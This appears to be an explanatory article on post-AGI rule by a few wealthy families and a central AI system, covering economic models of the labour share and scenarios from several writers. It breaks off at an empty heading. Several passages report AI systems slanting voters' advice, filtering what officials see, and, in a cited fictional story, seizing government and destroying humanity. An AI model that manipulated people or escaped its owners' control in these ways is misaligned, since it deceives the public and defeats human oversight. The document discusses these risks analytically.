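# Rule by a few wealthy families and a central AI system after AGI: the scenarios, how plausible they are, and whether they could be reversed

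## The scenario and the six conditions it depends on

Rule by a few wealthy families and a central AI system is a hypothetical form of society that could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Machines would do nearly all the work. A few families would own nearly all the factories, data centres and robots, and a central AI system, which might be one model or a few under common control, would direct most production for them. No country has ever worked this way, so claims about it rest on economic models, comparisons with past societies and personal judgement, with present-day data as a starting point.

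The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays tax, and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks, cleaners and gardeners. With good enough AI, it could convert the factory to make robots, which could keep the house and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would then need no customers or staff. Carvalho calls this a palace household.

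In the full scenario, a few such families make the large decisions, such as how much to invest, where to build and what the rest of the population receives. The central AI system turns their aims into plans, orders the materials, runs the machines and prepares the next options for them to choose from.

How everyone else would live is the least defined part of the scenario. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that most people could be materially better off than the very richest are today if the powerful allowed it. Carvalho expects scarcity and insecurity at best, and at worst the elimination of everyone outside the elite. Either outcome fits the scenario, because the owners decide what other people get and nobody can overrule them.

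### The economic terms

AGI covers only mental work. It could keep a restaurant's accounts and plan the menu, but someone would still have to carry the plates. Full automation goes further, with AI and robots able to do all economically valuable work, mental and physical, without human labour. Some writers count full robotics as part of AGI, as Trammell and Ho (2026) do in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI.

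Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. Hadshar cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals. Their combined forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but they gave the full automation of labour even odds only by 2116. The survey dates from 2023, which is old for this field.

Capital is everything productive other than human labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a barber shop, where the chair and scissors are capital and the barber's work is labour. Software, chips and robots are capital too. Money is only a claim on such things, though readers often miss this. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the same theme, includes a note correcting readers who took "capital" to mean cash and forgot the factories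 and data centres.

Total income is divided into the capital share, which goes to owners of capital, and the labour share, which goes to workers. Suppose a taxi fare leaves $20 after fuel, with $14 going to the driver and $6 to the car's owner. The labour share is then 70% and the capital share 30%. If the car drives itself, the owner collects the whole $20 and the capital share is 100%.

Dividing income between labour and capital is harder for a whole economy, since a self-employed baker earns partly from his own work and partly from his oven. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the International Labour Organization's figures for labour income count employees' pay and benefits, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed income that comes from work. Trammell says the capital share in developed countries has historically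 moved between 20% and 40%. Hadshar estimates that about half of the world's GDP, or some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Under full automation, that money would go to the machines' owners.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the expected gap between the incomes of two strangers who meet in the street, divided by twice the average income. If one has $100 and the other nothing, the gap is $100 and twice the average is also $100, so the Gini is 1. If they have $75 and $25, the gap is $50 and twice the average is still $100, so the Gini is 0.5. For the United States, Trammell puts the Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

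The Gini coefficient barely reflects changes at the very top, a weakness that matters a good deal for this subject. If a million people in a country of 100 million held everything in equal shares, the Gini would be 0.99. If twenty people did, it would be above 0.999999. Both would have a Gini close to 1, even though they would be very different societies.

### What counts as a family

A wealthy family here means a unit that holds wealth together and passes it on. American law offers a working definition, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote when it exempted family offices, the private firms that manage a rich family's money, from its rules for investment advisers. *Family Offices* (2011) counts as family every descendant within ten generations of a chosen common ancestor, who may be living or dead, along with spouses, former spouses, adopted children and stepchildren.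 The office may also serve the family's trusts, charities funded only by the family and companies the family wholly owns.

In an example from the SEC, a founder puts his fortune into a trust for his heirs. Someone in the fourth generation sets up an office to manage it, when the clients already reach down to the seventh. When later births would break the ten-generation limit, the office names someone in the third generation as the new common ancestor and keeps operating, but it has to drop some branches of the family. Northern Trust, which represented more than 400 family offices, told the SEC that some of these were already concentrating on their fifth to seventh generations.

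A family in this sense may include hundreds of people, few of whom decide anything, and the fortune can outlast all of them. Trusts can also stop heirs from spending the money quickly. Trammell considers this important because splurging by heirs has been one of the main limits on how long family fortunes last.

### The six conditions

The scenario comes about only if all of the following hold:

1. Labour is no longer needed.
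2. Ownership concentrates in a few families.
3. AI is centralised.
4. Politics does not undo the concentration.
5. The owners keep control.
6. The arrangement lasts.

Labour comes first because workers who can stop an economy can demand something in return for restarting it. Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. If one essential job cannot be automated, such as repairing high-voltage power lines, the people who do it can still bargain.

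A few families could rule only if they owned what everyone else depends on. The end of human labour would not be enough by itself, because machines could do all the work in a country where every citizen owned a share of them and received dividends instead of wages.

The easiest condition to overlook is that the AI is centralised. Ownership could be concentrated without this, with each palace household running its own robots on its own AI system. Carvalho argues that if AGI were cheap enough to run anywhere, the leading AI companies could no longer coerce people by cutting off their access, though he thinks elites might still abandon everyone else. A world of twenty families with twenty rival systems might still be grim, but the families would compete for land, electricity and allies, and an outsider refused by one family could try another.

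The scenario also depends on politics, because ownership is a legal claim and legislatures can change the law. A parliament could tax the fortunes, hand out shares to the public or nationalise the companies. Nationalisation would leave the state owning everything. Trammell mentions the most benign version of this, in which the state owns all capital and shares the proceeds equally. Whether the state would do so depends on who controls it, since officials who answered to nobody would be in much the same position as the families they had replaced.

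The owners must also keep control of the central AI system. If it stopped following their instructions, it would rule, and the families would be wealthy in name only. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a similar fictional story, in which two AGI systems built to run companies become a government. A minority of people accept them, a world war follows, and the AI side wins. The survivors live pleasantly under the systems' control until the machines have built an economy that doesn't need humans. The machines then destroy them.

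The scenario requires the regime to last more than a few decades. If it falls apart when its founders die, the next generation is free to try something else. The more serious possibility is lock-in, a state of affairs that, once established, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. The opposite is a reversible arrangement, which people outside the ruling group could still end with the means they would have and without unbearable losses. Hadshar doubts that an automated regime would be reversible, because if machines do all the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's.

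In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz breaks down a similar argument in much the same way, listing the assumptions behind Trammell's forecast that inequality would grow without limit. These include that machines replace all labour, that humans go on holding the capital and controlling their own decisions, that governments redistribute little, and that private property claims survive at any scale. The forecast doesn't require a central AI system, since inequality could grow under any number of competing ones, but a central system matters to the question of who rules.

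### A dictator with AI, and an AI without a master

A dictator who uses AI starts out in command of the state. In one of Hadshar's examples, developers train military AI systems to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the law, and he uses them to stage a coup. Hadshar calls the general danger "AI-enabled power concentration", which covers any route by which a few people come to make all the important decisions, including rule by a dictator or by owners. The dictator's power comes from his office and his army, which let him confiscate a fortune if he likes, while the owners may hold no office and are obeyed because they own what everyone needs. One kind of rule could turn into the other, for instance if a family bought control of the army's AI, or if a dictator's children inherited the companies he had seized.

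A takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend, could look almost identical to rule by a few families and their AI system to an outside observer. In both cases, machines would run everything and a few humans might still sign the orders. The difference is whether the system would change course if the owners told it to. Hadshar concedes that the boundary is not clean and expects many scenarios to mix human and AI power. Carvalho is not sure the distinction would comfort everyone else much, since rule by an AI-equipped oligarchy "may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

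### Twenty families and a free election

A rich but unequal democracy is harder to tell apart from the scenario, because ownership can be the same in both. For example, twenty families could own 95% of all shares in a country with free elections.

While the economy still depends on labour, this shareholding would give the families at most 19% to 38% of national income, assuming a capital share of 20% to 40%. In practice they would receive less, since houses and other assets outside the stock market earn income too. Most people would live on their wages. If full automation arrives and companies own nearly all the machines, the same shareholding would bring in close to 95% of national income.

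Even then the families might not rule. A share gives its holder dividends and a vote at the company's meetings, but no extra vote for parliament. Trammell and Ho make a related point about universal basic income, a cash payment to everyone: people who live on it own no capital, but they keep the right to elect the politicians who tax and regulate the firms. If voters elect a government that has promised to take 60% of all dividends, parliament passes the law, and the families protest but pay, then the country's wealth is concentrated but the families do not rule it.

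In another version of the scenario, the families' companies supply nearly all of the government's revenue, so a minister who opposes them cannot pay the pensions. Their AI systems advise most voters, with a slant that few people notice. Parties stop proposing the tax, or parliament passes it after the families have moved their investments abroad. Elections still take place on time and officials count the votes honestly, but the twenty families rule, with the same 95% of the shares as before. Hadshar describes a similar future, in which people still vote but governments mostly cater to huge AI companies.

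The difference is whether a majority that wanted to tax or break up the fortunes could pass a law to do so and have it carried out. This might be hard to judge while voters are content, because the extent of the owners' power becomes clear only when someone tries to take something from them.

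## The published scenarios and where they disagree

The published accounts of life after full automation each cover part of the scenario. They agree that most people lose their bargaining power once machines can do their jobs, but disagree about much of what follows, including whether the economy grows or shrinks and whether the rich would keep anyone else alive. All of them are thought experiments, though some of their steps rest on present-day evidence.

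### The AI industry joins the state, and families withdraw

Carvalho's scenario has the most steps and the worst ending. He calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but bad enough to need planning for. It comes about because the AI industry absorbs much of the world economy, democratic and egalitarian institutions break, and human productivity collapses.

In Carvalho's scenario, governments that need economic growth and fear losing to China begin by exempting AI companies from the rules on land, energy, copyright and data protection that slow them down. Then they put in public money, favour a few firms, and guard the models like military secrets, because a thief could copy a trained model remotely. By this point the industry and the security services form a single partnership, which Carvalho calls "the AI complex". He saw early signs of it in January 2025, when the White House hosted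 the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion private venture to build AI infrastructure, though the launch shows official favour and falls far short of a merger.

The complex then grows in two ways. State backing lets its companies raise money more cheaply than other firms, so they buy land, power suppliers and chipmakers. They can also charge more to businesses they don't own but that depend on their AI. For example, an accountancy firm might have dismissed most of its staff and rebuilt its work around a leading AI model. If the supplier doubles the price, the firm pays, because it can't quickly rehire and would lose clients with a weaker model. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The supplier can raise its price this way only if the leading AI companies refuse to undercut each other, which is easier when the government has kept their number small.

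The AI companies' wealth gives them political power. As wages disappear, the government loses its income tax revenue and has to strike a deal with the companies to pay for its basic functions, which gives them a say in what it funds. The companies could also withdraw their AI from a critic, or quietly make it worse, which the critic might never be able to prove. Cutting off a whole country would have the effect of a national strike.

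All this depends on AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho finished his paper nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and he accepts that the release made his first mechanism less likely. He adds that the profits might move to companies that build products on top of the models, as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. Those companies would have political influence, but he doesn't expect them to take over the economy.

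Palace households, families whose robots supply everything they need, could break democratic institutions even without a concentrated AI industry. Such a family no longer has to sell, hire or shop, so there are no transactions to tax. The state then runs short of money for schools and pensions, just as the rich stop needing educated workers. A closed circle of families could end up funding medical research and keeping the results to itself.

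Carvalho also expects less resistance than in the past, and some data support him. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases helped to quell it. Other people might not want to protest, because AI could give each of them a virtual world more attractive than the real one. If the process runs to its end, everyone is dead except a tiny elite, served by robots in palace households.

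The collapse in human productivity would bring that day closer. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode went from beating half the entrants in coding contests to beating 85%. A teenager who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If enough teenagers give up, the same program might beat 95% of the next generation without improving, and firms would then have more reason to use it. Carvalho describes similar feedback loops for transferable skills, learning from classmates and colleagues, and work habits picked up from role models.

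His evidence for a collapse on this scale is thin. The closest precedent he offers is the damage colonialism did to indigenous societies, but colonisers took land and children by force, so it's hard to separate the effects of new technology from those of conquest. His paper also contains a counterexample. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, players studied its moves and got better. In 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. The rest of the scenario doesn't depend on this collapse, since machines could make workers unnecessary even if people stayed as capable as they are now.

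A more serious difficulty is that the AI complex and the palace households are hard to combine in one scenario. A company that makes its money by overcharging accountants needs those accountants to have customers, but a palace household needs neither the accountants nor their customers. If the complex can switch off the household's robots, the family depends on it, and if it can't, the complex has lost much of its power. Carvalho doesn't say which would prevail. He does say that if AGI is cheap, the new elite will include people with established fortunes and connections as well as those close to the AI industry.

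### The vote survives but decides very little

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that some redistribution was likely by default, at least within wealthy countries, and that she didn't expect the United States to take the vote away from anyone. She worries that voting would stop affecting the decisions that matter.

In her account, AI progress speeds up and a few companies and governments pull ahead. She compares the effect of their AI systems to some organisations suddenly having ten or a hundred times as many staff while the others stay the same size. The leaders use this advantage to make deals, outplan their rivals and turn public opinion against their rivals. Inside each organisation, loyal AI systems replace employees who might have objected to an order, so fewer people control more work.

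In Hadshar's scenario, elections continue. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with the help of biased AI systems run by the big technology companies, so they select candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain. A few oligarchs settle foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what people believe. Hadshar leaves open whether a fairly broad set of organisations ends up in charge or only a handful of people.

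Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants this, including most of today's rich and powerful, who would lose out. Hadshar gave two main reasons they might still fail to stop it. Events could move too fast for existing institutions, and people might not understand what was happening, because the powerful would have better AI and could use it to confuse everyone else. This argument is more convincing about ordinary voters than about rival billionaires, who would have good AI of their own and a strong motive to pay attention.

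Hadshar's profile, first published in April 2025 and updated that December, includes a more detailed story with invented companies and dates. In 2029 a firm called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers, which give it more influence than the seats do.

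By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would put 60% of the country's AI computing power under one company. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks it, and he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, most of which are Apex or Paradox products, hear that the merger is good for the country.

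The American economy has tripled by 2035, which is about 20% growth a year counting from 2029. The executives could seize power openly by then but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members see. Hadshar presents the story as one of many possible illustrations. Hadshar describes a central AI system much more fully than Carvalho does, but never says who owns Apex's shares, and the plot wouldn't have to change if pension funds owned all of them.

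The tripling also conflicts with Carvalho's view that GDP could shrink dramatically. They differ partly because GDP leaves out most of what a household makes for itself, so a palace household could live in extraordinary luxury and add very little to GDP. The two writers also expect different behaviour. Hadshar's companies keep selling, pay tax and want to run the country, while Carvalho's families would prefer to leave the country.

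### Everyone is comfortable, and nobody can rise

The December 2024 essay whose readers mistook capital for cash describes a future that might have no poverty. Its concern is that society could stop changing, leaving the people who were rich when AI replaced labour permanently at the top.

The argument begins with how hard it is today to turn money into results. Jeff Bezos already had $4.7 billion when he started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, and SpaceX still overtook it. The author credits SpaceX's exceptional people and intense culture. One reader replied that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin, which weakens the example. Good people are hard to identify, and many of them won't work on a project they don't believe in. AI removes both problems, because an owner who has found one excellent AI researcher can run a thousand copies of it, and none of them will resign.

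People without capital lose the usual ways to gain wealth and influence. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without needing human founders. Scientists and writers would compete with machines that do their work better. Politics might be the least affected career, because voters will probably still want a human in office.

In the best version, society resembles a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. Everyone lives well on the proceeds of AI, and a family's standing depends on what a relative did before AGI, such as working at an AI company. In a worse version, trillionaires answer to nobody and their heirs form a permanent aristocracy. In the worst version, states and companies compete by spending less and less on people, until no people are left.

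The author supports the comfortable version with a calculation. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold, or double 16 times, before the gift came to the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take a few years if wealth doubled every few months, but almost four centuries if it grew 3% a year. The result therefore depends heavily on the speed of growth, and on the assumption that the billionaires would keep giving.

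Several readers doubted that any society could stay so fixed. One pointed out that emperors and medieval lords also believed their position was permanent, until technology changed. Another noted that patient savers would slowly overtake families who spent more. Both may be right, but patient saving only changes who is richest among people who already own something, because a person with no capital and no labour they can sell has nothing to save.

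### Older versions

The American science writer Marshall Brain had already combined many of these elements in *Manna*, a short novel first published in 2003. In the novel, the rich own America's businesses and natural resources and control its government, army and robotic security forces. Elections take place, but only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot, much as in Hadshar's account. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, and the police arrest anyone who even discusses a protest.

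A computer network called Manna manages everyone else. When it fires the narrator, Jacob, it already has data showing that he can't pay next month's rent, that no employer wants him and that nobody in the city has offered him a room, so two robots walk him to a bus. He now lives in a windowless brown cube that originally held 76,800 people, and the authorities are adding bunk beds to double that number. He has a bed, a television and three acceptable meals a day. If he walks too far from the building, robots politely give him a made-up reason to turn back, and if he ignores them he wakes up in his room.

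*Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”* (Basic Income News, 2014) calls the novel essentially a thought experiment and reads it as a case for basic income. The plot supports this reading in one respect, because Jacob's government used to pay welfare in cash and stopped when it found that giving poor people choices was expensive. Jacob isn't starving, but he has no money of his own and no way to leave.

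Brain blames ownership. His other society, in Australia, has the same kind of robots, but a billion people each paid $1,000 for a share in the company that owns everything. Every shareholder gets 1,000 credits a week to spend on whatever the robots make. It's a utopia with some odd features, such as a permanent record of everywhere a person walks. Jacob escapes to it because his father bought two shares for him years earlier, so even the happy ending depends on what a family owned before the robots came.

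In *Four Futures* (2016), the American writer Peter Frase asked what automation would lead to if resources were plentiful or scarce and if society were equal or hierarchical. He called the combination of scarcity and hierarchy exterminism. In that scenario, there isn't enough for everybody, and the rich kill the poor because they no longer need them as workers and see them as a danger. Carvalho similarly suggests that elites might see no reason for other people to exist once robots can provide the same services with less energy.

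*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, covers a wider range of scenarios. In one, people keep a superintelligent AI locked up and live off what it invents, so the outcome depends on who those people are. This is close to rule by the owners of a central AI system, but it doesn't involve wealthy families. Carvalho discusses a more optimistic idea from the book, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's "Digital Athens", in which machines do the work that slaves did for Athenian citizens and everyone is free to make art and argue about politics. He objects that it assumes democracy will survive, when that is what's in doubt.

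### The main versions compared

| Version | Who owns | Who directs the AI | Elections | What other people receive | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | AI companies tied to the state; later also self-sufficient families | The AI complex, or each family for itself | Disappear with the democratic state | Scarcity at best | A tiny elite lives alone with its robots |
| Hadshar, speaking to 80,000 Hours | A small, very rich group | The heads of a few companies and governments | Continue, with screened candidates | Handouts, though people in poor countries may starve | A few people or organisations make the decisions that matter |
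| Apex story, Hadshar | Not stated | Apex and Paradox executives, through a council | Not described, though there is still a president | Whatever income the council redistributes | The executives steer every major decision by 2035 |
| Static society | Whoever had capital when AI replaced labour | Many owners and states | Can survive | A good income in the better cases | Ranks become permanent; at worst, extinction |
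| America in *Manna*, Brain | The rich | The rich, through the state and its robots | A façade | A bed, a television and meals | Most people stay in the cubes; a few leave for Australia |

The scenarios differ most on what happens to everyone else. Carvalho expects elites to stop sharing once they neither need workers nor fear revolt. Hadshar thinks that politicians will still want votes and that handouts are a cheap way to get them. In Brain's scenario, the rich pay for the cubes mainly so that they don't have to see anyone sleeping in the street. These are guesses about motives, and small differences between them lead to outcomes as far apart as a generous income and a windowless room.

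### What each version argues and what it assumes

Only Carvalho argues at length that labour will no longer be needed. When earlier machines took over physical work, people moved to jobs that required more thought, but he sees no higher kind of work left for people once machines also think better than they do. He says much less about when robots will be good enough to run a farm. Hadshar relies on forecasts and on the general abilities of AI. The static society scenario starts from the assumption that labour won't be needed, and in *Manna* this has already happened.

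None of these scenarios shows that ownership would narrow to a few families. Carvalho explains how companies could absorb an economy, but the family with the car factory is already rich when he introduces it, and he doesn't say how many such families there would be. The static-society essay gives reasons existing owners would stay ahead of everyone else, but there could be millions of those owners. In *Manna*, the rich are a whole class with their own walled cities. Trammell and Patel's model, covered in a later section, deals with this gap more directly.

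Hadshar gives the strongest argument that a central AI system could emerge. A lead in automated research could help the leader extend that lead, and a frightened government could put the remaining competitors under one council. Carvalho also argues for centralisation, but the palace households he describes don't depend on it. The static society scenario has no central system, and many owners keep trading with one another at market prices.

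All of these writers try to explain why politics would fail to undo the concentration. The most developed explanations are Hadshar's, that elections are captured, and Carvalho's, that the tax base vanishes. The static society scenario notes that large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never from a decision to share. It also argues that a state has less reason to care for people whose work it doesn't need, an idea its author later expanded as "the intelligence curse". Brain's explanation is surveillance and robot police.

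The owners' control over their AI is the least discussed part of these scenarios. Carvalho calls loss of control a genuine concern but sets it aside as a different subject. The Apex story depends on the council's AI systems serving Apex's interests faithfully and undetected for years, but Hadshar gives no reason in it why the executives could be sure they would. One of Brain's Australian characters says that robots control the humans in America, so it is unclear whether the rich control Manna or are merely well treated by it.

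The static-society essay has the fullest argument about how long such rule would last, since permanence is its subject. Carvalho warns of a point of no return, and in his worst case nobody is left to object. Hadshar expects rulers with the best AI to use it to secure their position, though her story covers only six years.

Few of these accounts give family ownership and a central AI system equal attention. Hadshar shows in detail how executives could govern through their AI, but not how they or their children would come to own the economy. Carvalho describes both a central AI complex and households that own everything they need, but doesn't explain how the two would coexist. *Manna* puts rich owners and an all-seeing network in the same country, but never shows an owner giving the network an order.

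## Whether income would flow almost entirely to capital

The scenario's first condition is that labour is no longer needed. Economists study this by asking how the share of income going to workers changes as the number of machines grows. Past evidence suggests that workers gain when capital accumulates. Economists have to use models to study whether workers would still gain under full automation, and those models give different answers.

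### Complements and substitutes

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. A workshop with ten carpenters and ten hammers gains little from ninety more, so their owner would have to rent them out for almost nothing. If the hammers could work without carpenters, all hundred would be in use.

Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a small group who own every oasis in a desert. Each owner can earn more by digging another well. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before, and everyone else gets cheap water.

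The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages rising 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often build this number into a formula for a country's output:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight of capital in production is a, and r sets how easily capital and labour replace each other. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), so r = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5 and r = 0.5 gives 2. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a machine earns its owner what one more machine would add. The capital share is then aK^r divided by everything inside the square brackets.

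Suppose a is one third, labour (L) stays at 1, and capital (K) grows from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 2, K^r is the square root of 100, which is 10. Capital contributes a third of that, or 3.33, and labour contributes 0.67, for a total of 4. Output is 4 squared, or 16, and the capital share is 3.33/4, or 83%. With an elasticity of 0.5, K^r is only 1/100, and the capital share falls to about 0.5%.

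| | K = 1 | K = 100, elasticity 0.5 | K = 100, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.000 | 1.493 | 16.000 |
| Capital share | 33% | 0.5% | 83% |
| Wage | 0.667 | 1.485 | 2.667 |
| Owners' total income | 0.333 | 0.007 | 13.333 |

If the owners have a hundred times as many machines as before, they earn about a fiftieth of what they used to when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 0.5, and forty times what they used to when it is 2.

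### When wages would fall

Wages quadruple in the last column, even though the labour share falls from 67% to 17%. A falling labour share therefore doesn't by itself mean poverty. In this formula, adding machines never lowers the wage. Even if machines and workers were perfect substitutes, so that output was K/3 + 2L/3, the wage would stay at 0.67 while the labour share fell to 2%.

Wages would fall only if something else changed, most likely the range of jobs machines can do, which the formula roughly captures through a. Suppose a new AI system raises a from one third to two thirds overnight, with the elasticity at 2 and no new machines yet. The wage halves, from 0.67 to 0.33, and recovers only when the capital stock reaches 6.25 times its original size. Workers could be worse off for years if automation spread faster than companies could build data centres and robots.

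*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) holds the amounts of capital and labour fixed while machines take over one task after another. Workers earn only what they add in the tasks they still do, and their income collapses once no tasks are left. This result depends on the fixed capital stock, which is an odd assumption if robots can build robots.

Living standards could also fall while pay stayed the same. If data centres drove up the price of land and electricity, the same wage would buy less food and heating. A worker might be unemployable at any wage if their presence slowed down the machines around them, for example if warehouse robots had to stop whenever a person came near.

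The scenario depends less on wages than on how far output would fall if everyone stopped working. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, output falls to zero without labour, however many machines there are. If it is 2, a general strike reduces output by 89% when the capital stock K is 1, but by only 31% when K is 100. Workers are four times richer at the higher level of capital, but they have much less bargaining power.

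### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Wars and spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. His argument requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, since otherwise the owners' savings would push down the return on capital and raise wages.

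In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has historically been below 1. The capital share has stayed roughly level for centuries while the capital stock has grown enormously. One would expect this if production needs both machines and workers, much as people spend similar amounts on left and right shoes. It would be a coincidence if machines could easily replace workers. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have lower capital shares.

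Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour. If robots could do the same jobs as workers, a country with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% more efficient as from doing the same for the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. The richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate, whereas growth should have kept accelerating if capital could multiply without more workers.

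The essay's statistical evidence comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which reviews 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run US elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. At those values, the hundredfold increase in capital in the example would cut the capital share from 33% to between 0.2% and 20%. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, reviews 3,186 estimates and finds an average of 0.9, which drops to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two problems of method. Both reviews put the elasticity below 1, though they differ a lot on its value.

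Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce relative to output in the mid-twentieth century. If the elasticity were below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and changing prices. He found that the amount of capital and its share of income then moved in opposite directions, as an elasticity below 1 implies.

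### Why full automation would be different

All these estimates come from economies in which production still required human labor at some stage. Even if a factory looks fully automated, people dug the ore for its robots and repaired the trucks that delivered them. Trammell told Patel in June 2026 (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*) that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is only about 50% when the whole supply chain is counted.

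If robots could do every step of production, from mining to retail, a lack of workers would no longer delay new robot factories. The thousandth robot might be nearly as useful as the tenth. Capital could then grow far faster than the population without its return collapsing, and nearly all income would go to its owners. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty will probably be right about the future.

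The argument requires only that each product have a machine-made alternative that buyers regard as close enough, and that capital be abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages. Good data support the historical part of the argument, but the rest is deduced from what full automation would mean, and no past estimate of the elasticity can confirm it.

### Essential work that machines can't do

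Income could flow mostly to workers instead if even one essential task still needed people. Suppose robots could do everything in housebuilding except the safety inspection. Extra robots would leave more houses waiting for inspectors, who could then charge far more. Economists call such a task a bottleneck. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could rise if AI made the economy far more productive but left it short of labour for some important goods.

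In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen if no such task existed. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the world's computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if growth stalls without more of it, as with energy, food and science. Growth can continue without more of what he calls supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and customer support.

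Suppose AI ran the power stations while people handled all the deliveries. Electricity output would keep growing with computing power, but deliveries would stay limited by the number of drivers. At some point the economy would gain more from using new computers for deliveries than for electricity. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck, so machines would eventually work on all of them, though people may work alongside them.

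After AGI, a worker would be worth only as much as the computing power needed to do their job. If a machine needs 1,000 units of computing to do a bookkeeper's job, no firm will pay the bookkeeper more than those units cost. Total wages would therefore have a ceiling, while the economy would keep growing as it adds computing power, so labour's share of income would approach zero. Restrepo nonetheless expects average wages to be higher than before AGI.

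His paper became known for a more comforting idea, reported in Fortune (2026), that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough. This would preserve jobs without preserving the labour share, because employers would have reason to replace waiters, for example, if their pay rose above the cost of replacing them.

Restrepo's result describes the long run, and his figures suggest the economy could take decades to get there. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28, at least 80,000 times the computers' total. On his figures, computing power has grown tenfold about every six years since 2007. At that pace, the computers would take 30 to 40 years to match the brains, after which the labour share could be at most half. This assumes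 that replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a human brain has. Nobody knows whether it does, and more efficient AI would bring the date forward.

Two economists who discussed the paper on empiricrafting thought that socially or physically constrained work would probably keep the labour share above zero for centuries. Their prediction would hold even if the share fell to 1%.

Physical work might be the last to be automated, because tasks that are easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that if computing power eventually stops growing, people could keep an essential physical job simply because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if no amount of computing could automate it.

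Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay the fall in the labour share. An essential job that machines could never do would prevent the fall, but it's hard to think of one. People repair power lines with hands, eyes and brains, and there is no obvious reason a machine could never match these. A permanent limit on energy or computing power seems more likely to preserve labour's share of income.

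Labour income might also survive even if no task remains one that only people can do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which such tasks shrink towards nothing. In the model, workers can still earn a good income if better tools or more capital raise their productivity fast enough to make up for the lost tasks. Their share of total income could still shrink, however, if the owners' income grew faster.

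### Work that people want from people

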